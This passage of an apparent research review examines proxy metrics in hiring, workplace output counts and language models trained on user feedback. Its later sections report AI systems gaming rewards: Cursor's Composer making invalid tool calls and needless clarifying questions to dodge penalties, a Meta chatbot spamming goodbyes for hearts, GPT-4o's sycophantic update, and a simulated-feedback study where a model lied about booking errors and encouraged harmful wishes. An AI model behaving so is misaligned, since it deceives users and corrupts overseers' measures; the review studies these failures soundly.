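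The odds of churn were 4.3% lower among users exposed to the new ranking (p = 0.128). If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight. Matches were 5.4% higher, which was also not statistically significant, and there was no sign that more companies left. Recruiters from both groups saw some of the same users, which makes the groups harder to compare. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the new ranking kept more people on the site or that it reduced matches.

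All of these outcomes are proxies for what a job seeker wants. A match requires a scout and a reply, although Ute and colleagues do not give the platform's exact definition. They counted users as churned if they had been active in the four weeks before the test but did not log in during it. Someone who found a job and stopped looking would count as churned. Churn is closer than matches to the platform's commercial goal, but nobody measured whether users were hired or liked the job.

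### Job tests and managers who overrule them

Selecting people by a measured score can work well. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test's supplier had looked for the questions that best predicted later performance, and rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they preferred.

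The researchers mainly measured tenure, which was a sensible proxy because the median completed job lasted only 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between locations and hiring dates. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

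When managers overruled the test more often, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available, their hires left sooner. Tenure fell by about 6% for each standard deviation increase in a manager's rate of such exceptions. The managers might have been right about the individuals they picked, so the researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

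Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, did not support another possible explanation, that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers. Introducing the test increased tenure without significantly changing output, although this measure leaves out quality.

The optimisation pressure was mild because almost half of all applicants were green. A manager who followed the test was choosing from roughly the better half of the pool, not from the top 0.1%. Nobody randomly assigned managers to follow or ignore the test. The data also omit job offers that applicants turned down, so a manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would look like one who had overruled the test.

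### Interviews led by AI

Employers can also make the interview itself more consistent. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or the AI.

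The AI interviews raised the share of applicants who received an offer from 8.70% to 9.73%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, mostly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. Recruiters may have been more generous to applicants they had not interviewed themselves, since they gave these applicants higher interview scores, but a lower bar would probably have made those who accepted less likely to start and stay.

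In transcripts, the AI covered more topics on average and drew out more of the conversation that had predicted offers in human interviews, which may explain why the applicants it interviewed received more offers. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes.

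The company chose its own measures of hiring quality, which were whether people started the job and whether they stayed a month. Both are short-term. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. The experiment is good evidence for collecting information consistently, but it did not test a model trained to maximise offers or retention.

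### Language models as screeners

An employer can ask a general-purpose language model to screen CVs without training it on hiring records. Because there is then no hiring label to trace, researchers test such models on CVs they have written or altered. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), for example, removes required skills from a CV or adds preferred ones. Its audit put 210 CVs through four models, 20 times each, on the principle that anyone with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist.

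Presentation can affect a screening result even when the qualifications stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote each candidate's profile in several styles and layouts, and discarded versions that changed the evidence of competence. Across six model set-ups, those that were better at identifying stronger candidates did not necessarily give the same candidate more consistent results.

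The software an applicant uses can also matter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) paired eleven models that wrote cover letters with nine that judged them, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each (*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*). The judging models consistently preferred letters from certain models, regardless of the candidates' quality, and also favoured their own output. In simulations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if the judging model had written their CV summary than if a human had, with the content held constant.

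Applicants who discover an employer's preferred model could therefore raise their scores without becoming better candidates. This would be the adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The experiments show that this is possible, but they don't measure how many real applicants do it.

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications, a different pattern from the one reported at Amazon. A supplier's assurance that its model never saw past hiring decisions therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

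### Inherited bias or proxy drift

A model inherits bias from a label when it reproduces an error already in the records, so the error is present from the first prediction. Proxy drift would instead develop as optimisation continued. To demonstrate drift in hiring, researchers would need to measure job performance independently at several levels of optimisation pressure or across successive versions of a model. The job-test study comes closest to this, and in that study output per hour held steady while tenure rose.

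The evidence of harm points mainly to patterns inherited from past hiring. In the data that Li and colleagues used, Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires. The supervised model learned from those hires, and Black and Hispanic people made up a similar share, 4.2%, of the applicants it selected. The data can't show how much of the hiring gap was unfair, but the model could reproduce the gap without drifting from its training data. Its hiring yield was also far better than the recruiters'.

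Drift could begin when a company retrains a model on its own selections. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the system accepts only one type of applicant and every accepted applicant succeeds. Retraining on these successes pushes the model's setting to its maximum, because the data never include outcomes for rejected applicants that could counter the trend. Li and colleagues found a milder version in a simulation where Black applicants steadily became more likely to be hired. The supervised model took much longer than the exploring one to adjust to this change, because it seldom selected Black applicants.

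Leaving the final choice to people may not break this loop. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs using recommendations from simulated AI models that favoured candidates of certain races, and concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency. If a company records such choices as human decisions and trains on them, the next model learns partly from the last one's recommendations.

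## Workplace systems trained on output counts

Once someone starts work, software can record their output by the minute, though their employer may wait months to learn whether it hired the right person. Call-centre systems log handle time (the length of each call or chat), and warehouse scanners log items per hour. Code repositories log which changes developers merged (added to the shared program), and coding assistants log which suggestions developers accepted. Most of these records measure throughput or can be used to calculate it.

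### From a work log to a training set

Suppose call centre staff tend to hang up on difficult callers after two minutes, and the log records these calls as short and completed. The damage depends on what system the company trains on the log.

- An assistant, which suggests what staff should say, learns wording that ends difficult calls early.
- A scheduler, which predicts how long work will take, learns that difficult calls last two minutes. It then assigns too few people, which gives the rest more reason to hang up.
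- A performance model, which predicts who will do well, learns that people who hang up are good at the job.

The scheduler is trained to predict the length of a call, and its predictions could be perfectly accurate. The mistake is treating that length as the time needed to help the caller.

### A support assistant trained on outcomes

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a real assistant much like the one in the support-desk example. The assistant was used at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, spend about 40 minutes per chat on questions about things such as payroll, taxes and account access. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, reads the chat and suggests replies that the agent can send, edit or ignore.

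The assistant's supplier trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes, including whether the agent had resolved the problem and how long the chat took. The supplier gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), indicates that the software company, not the supplier, decided who counted as a top performer. The supplier also trained the assistant to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

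An auditor would want to see the rule for choosing top performers. The company paid its agents bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour and resolution rate, and managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. If the company also used these targets to pick its top performers, the targets influenced both how agents behaved in the transcripts and which transcripts counted most.

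Agents got the assistant at different times, mainly because two trainers had to run all the introductory sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in the work of agents who had it with changes in the work of agents who did not yet have it. Their data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the assistant.

| Outcome | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
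| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not significant |
| Customer satisfaction | 80 | −0.12, effectively no change |

The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. Chats per hour rose both because chats were shorter and because agents handled more of them at once.

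With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. The researchers ranked skill by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, separately from the company's list of top performers. After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Agents who had used it for a few months worked faster even when it was down, which suggests they had learnt from it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

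Customers became more polite. The average sentiment of their messages, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.18, or about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving fell from 25% by about 10 percentage points. This last figure is less reliable than the others because people leave a job only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person before and after. Managers may also have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

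### Why quality held up, and for whom it didn't

This is the best evidence that a company can train a workplace system partly on a measure of speed without visibly harming the average quality of the work. Some features of the design may explain why.

The labels included resolution as well as speed. Top support agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. A resolution label rewards those questions when they work, which handling time alone would not. It was also fairly hard for agents to inflate, because the company calculated it with an algorithm whose inputs included the chat text and the customer's later contacts, so an agent could not raise it just by closing a ticket.

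Optimisation pressure was weak too. Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and the system offered none on topics where it had too little training data. A system that automatically sent the reply with the highest predicted score would test the same labels much more severely.

These explanations are untested. The study measures the effect of the whole product, and nobody compared this assistant with one trained without handling time or without extra weight for top performers.

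It also did not measure whether the advice was correct. A shop owner who gets the wrong answer about payroll tax may give the agent a high rating and discover the mistake only when a penalty arrives, and the chat would probably still count as resolved. Some subcontractors did not consistently record quality, so the results on resolution cover only some of the agents. The data end in June 2021, too early to show the effects of retraining such a system for years.

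For the most skilled agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly but significantly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. These agents' conversations supply much of the training data, so the next model could be trained on the last one's suggestions. The study found no sign of decline, since agents who joined later, and so used a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had.

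A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar problem among the best agents. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings. But customers were no less likely to come back with the same issue within three days, so the higher ratings did not mean that the agents were solving more problems.

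Among the top fifth of agents by previous ratings, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in it. Ni and colleagues tested access to an assistant but did not vary the labels used to train it, so the trial can't show that a proxy metric caused the decline. The result still gives buyers a reason to ask for both ratings and repeat contacts, broken down by staff skill.

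### Klarna's claims

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant talk to customers directly. Gizmodo reports that Klarna claimed its chatbots handled two thirds of customer service conversations within their first month, and that AI was doing the work of 700 agents. The 2024 announcement sent shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance sharply down, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

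In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work. He said the result was "lower quality", in remarks that Fortune (2025) also reported, and promised to invest in human support.

Siemiatkowski's remark is about how Klarna organised its service. He did not say that cost or speed was a training label. The assistant could have stayed the same throughout, and Klarna could have given it conversations it was never able to handle. In that case a proxy metric still caused the harm, but through a management decision, and retraining the assistant on better labels might not help.

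The earlier claims are no easier to interpret. If the assistant gives a customer a wrong answer and the customer has to come back twice, the log contains three conversations instead of one. If that log were used to compare the assistant with 700 agents, the wrong answer would make the assistant look more productive.

The company also had something to promote on both occasions. Siemiatkowski had said in 2023 that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that by the time of his remarks on quality, he was testing a scheme for people to log in and answer customers remotely, which he hoped would replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna still outsourced. Klarna did not give up on automation either. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from hiring freelance support agents, it was still not replacing employees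 who left. March (2025) reported later that month, in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, that Siemiatkowski had clarified his comments.

To learn what happened to quality, an outsider would need to compare the rates of repeat contacts and correct answers in similar conversations handled by people and by the assistant. An executive's remark can't replace that comparison, even when the remark is against the company's interest.

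### Fixed quotas and learned pace

In warehouses and delivery work, output counts don't measure workers' safety. A scanner records that someone picked an item but not whether they twisted their back to reach it, and a delivery app records an arrival but not a skipped break. However, injuries at a site with a demanding pace don't prove that a learned system caused them, because a manager can set a dangerous quota without one.

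The remedy depends on whether the pace is fixed or learned. If a company sets a fixed quota of 100 items an hour, it can only change the number or stop enforcing it, because there is no training data to correct. Software calculates a learned pace from past output, and that pace can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose five warehouse workers pick 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, and the software sets the target at the average rate of current employees. The first target is 100. The two slowest workers miss it and leave, which raises the average to 110. The worker who picks 100 then leaves, and the target becomes 115. The target rises even though nobody works faster, because the calculation excludes people who left, perhaps through injury. This is another case of the selective labels problem. Under a fixed quota of 100, three of the five would still have their jobs.

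Managers can also raise targets without a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that call centres commonly do this when too many workers reach their targets, so people who work faster with an assistant's help can lose their bonuses.

To find out what caused an injury problem, an auditor needs to know when each change in pace happened, how the new pace was set and how many injuries occurred per hour worked. If injuries rise with the pace however the company sets it, the remedy is a slower pace. If they rise mainly after the software recalculates targets, the company should also look at whose records the software uses.

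### A target of twice as many code changes

Software companies also measure output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and named merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure.

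He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Here the count was a target for people who used AI tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, not a label for training the tools. But coding agents can learn from the changes that users accept or merge, so it helps to know what a record of merged changes looks like after a push like this one.

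Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for growth common to the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that the AI tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

An obvious suspicion is that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few:

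- Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose when each developer began using AI, and went on rising as they used it more.
- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.
- New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole.
- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

This is fairly strong evidence against gaming, but it does not show how valuable the extra code was. The growth in bug fixes, for instance, could mean that developers were fixing old bugs or that AI-written code had introduced new ones.

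The clearest change was in code review. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, and the company increasingly used automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of quick follow-up fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This evidence can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, and their data do not include defects or service failures.

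The "merged" label in these records has changed meaning. In 2024 it usually meant that a colleague had looked at the code, but by 2026 it often meant that only software had. A model trained on both years would treat the two kinds of merge as equal. The developer can reduce the problem by recording who reviewed each change, and either giving less weight to those no person reviewed or having people check a sample.

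Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are based on respondents' impressions, not on counts of pull requests.

### From commits to downloads

A count of code changes can also rise much faster than the amount of software people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many who appeared not to use AI could have been using it privately.

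With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone), lines of code rose about 17-fold. Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose 2.8-fold. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and finished releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience.

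Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the code coming in and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. No amount of extra code could raise it by more than 26%.

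The extra commits may be waiting for someone to review and release them, so they are not necessarily worthless or gamed. New apps may get little use because they are poor or because people need more time to find them. The study infers quality only from figures such as ratings and downloads, and leaves out software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses.

These results still suggest that the easiest counts to collect are the worst to train on. A model trained to produce more lines of code would be optimising a measure that rose 17-fold while releases rose by less than a third. Releases are closer to the goal, but they are rare, so they provide far fewer labels. Each release may also depend on hundreds of commits, which makes it hard to tell which commits helped. Hiring systems have the same difficulty with job ratings.

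### Token leaderboards

Some companies have begun measuring how much AI their staff use, usually by counting tokens, the chunks of text a few characters long that a language model processes. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by the tokens they exchanged with AI models and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend", according to an essay in DT Next. Amazon has also tracked tokens on internal leaderboards and set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

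Amazon staff responded by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their usage totals. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports this, citing Financial Times interviews with employees. Officially, the totals do not count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers look at them anyway. The accounts do not show how many people inflated their use or by how much.

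People who game a metric this way waste computing power and mislead managers, but this becomes a training problem only if someone uses the logs for training, and neither article reports that Amazon or Meta has done so.

A company could easily train an AI agent on gamed usage data by accident. It might want the agent to work like its most experienced AI users, pick those users by token count, and train on their sessions. If those users had created pointless tasks to climb a token leaderboard, the agent would learn to do the same. Before using such logs, the company should compare sessions from before and after the leaderboard began, and ask a sample of the heaviest users what they did with the results.

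## Language models trained on user reactions

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants record how much people use them and how they react, such as by clicking a thumbs-up, leaving a heart, picking the better of two answers or keeping code the model wrote. Developers can turn these reactions into a reward and train the model to earn more of it. Support staff could ignore a bad suggestion from their assistant, but a chatbot's reply goes straight to the user, including any faults caused by the reward.

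### From a reaction to a reward

The usual process has four steps:

1. Record people's reactions to the model's replies.
2. Train a reward model to predict those reactions.
3. Have the language model write new replies, and score them with the reward model.
4. Adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and repeat from step 3.

When people choose between two replies, A and B, developers commonly assume that

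P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the replies. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 point predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and a lead of 3 points predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, a confident wrong answer can end up with the higher score.

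*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the probability that a user will give a reply from Meta's AI chatbot a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. Every reply without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user hated it or read it and left.

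Software can record a user's reaction without a click by checking later whether the code a model wrote is still there and counting a surviving edit as a success. The programmer may have kept the code because it works or because they haven't found the bug yet.

### The over-optimisation experiment

Researchers need human judgements at many stages of training to find out when optimising against a reward model starts to do harm, and collecting them is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of people.

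The researchers called this reference model the "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, 90,000 of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is zero if every reply is as likely as it was at the start, and grows as the model's replies become less typical of the original. The curves use its square root, d.

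The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n replies and sends the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 4 replies gives a d of about 0.8, choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives 3.2. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further. The fitted curves for the gain in reference score, R, are

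best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constant α describes how quickly the reference score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls back to zero at d = 4. Best-of-n always peaks at half the value of d where the gain returns to zero, while reinforcement learning peaks at about 37% of that value. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

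Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which makes it less likely that the formula fits only the earlier results.

They connect the two constants with the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Noise in the proxy makes α smaller than the proxy score would suggest, which is regressional failure. They attribute β mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long.

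Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the reference score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better replies than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance.

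Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the reference model, but not the gap between the reference model and what people want. If human raters had taught the reference model to prefer flattery, the experiment would count a more flattering reply as a real improvement. The proxy and reference models may also share errors, because both are language models of the same type. Real over-optimisation could therefore start earlier than the curves show.

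### Later experiments

The same pattern appears in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on replies people preferred or rejected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgement of the replies as the reference. Correcting for reply length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

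Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation can't help without more data. But data help very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling by only 41%.

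The experiments used a reference model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It is useful for deciding how hard to optimise, but the reference was again a model, so the result has the same limit as the 2022 curves.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the researchers checked how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to those of the previous one. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on prompts from real users. Version 12 won 70.7%, but in a week-long live test, engagement among people who used it was 2.9% lower than with the previous version.

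Version 12 had won only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from Meta's internal testing, which was a warning. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two rates as a sign of trouble and try to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement improved again. This is weak evidence for the exact threshold, which is based on a single failure. The live test measured engagement, so it shows that the reward model failed to predict another proxy metric, not that users lost anything they valued on reflection.

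### Hearts and goodbyes

Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot looked like a promising proxy. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from the heart model correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show what would happen once Meta trained one to do so.

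Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). At each training step the model wrote four replies and learned from the best. The researchers then tested the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
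|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, even though saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. In one example, a user typed gibberish and the version with the highest weight responded with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

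The support desk in the opening example had the same problem, but this case involved a working product, and the rate of hearts rose. The extra hearts came mostly from role play, relationship advice and companionship, where people may well want a warmer tone. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the helpfulness score came from another reward model, so neither figure shows whether users got better help.

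### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

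OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no comparison of the same update with and without the reward based on user clicks. It calls its account an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

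The live test measured clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. It could therefore have the same flaw as the new reward, because a user who enjoys flattery is likely to click thumbs-up whether the click is used for testing or for training.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after release and decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

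OpenAI has since promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, even if only human testers have noticed them and live tests look good.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions far more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

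1. Release a version of the model and collect billions of tokens of interactions with it.
2. Convert users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model.
4. Run a set of coding tests to catch any serious decline.
5. Release the new version if it passes.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Each round of training uses reactions to the current model rather than an older one. Gao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Their reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of βd ln k if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Meta's live tests offer some support, since training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more user engagement than training on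 older prompts.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test and reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three figures improved, but they come from Cursor itself, which gives no sample sizes, starting levels or margins of error. No outsider has repeated the test.

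Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. Like other coding agents, it calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Training makes the penalised attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, more probability goes to other responses, including invalid calls. Cursor describes the calls as deliberate, but this process could produce them without any planning by the model.

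Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the invalid calls. They fixed the fault by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In the example above, the model would then lose 1 point for an invalid call, so an honest attempt would be the better choice. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct bad tool calls. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the reward for the whole task, so Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake and then trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it.

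The other fault let Composer avoid risk by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower that reward, so asking a question postponed the risk. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking further questions instead of doing the work. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor caught this because it was monitoring that share, and changed the reward function until the share stabilised. It has not published the new formula.

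Meta's chatbot asked too few questions and Composer asked too many, so a supplier can't fix this kind of fault with a general rule for or against questions. The heart reward didn't account for whether the user still needed help, and Composer's reward didn't penalise delay.

Needless questions can also make a quality measure look better. Suppose a model receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 95% of its easy edits and 60% of its hard ones. If it attempts every request, users keep 81 of 100 edits. If it answers every hard request with a question, they keep 57 of 60 edits. The share kept rises from 81% to 95%, although the model has done less useful work. Cursor's 2.28% gain would be more informative alongside the number of edits in each version.

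### Simulated users who reward harm

Some researchers use language models to play the users, because real users take time to react and an experiment that might harm them would be unethical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four kinds of conversation. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

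| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

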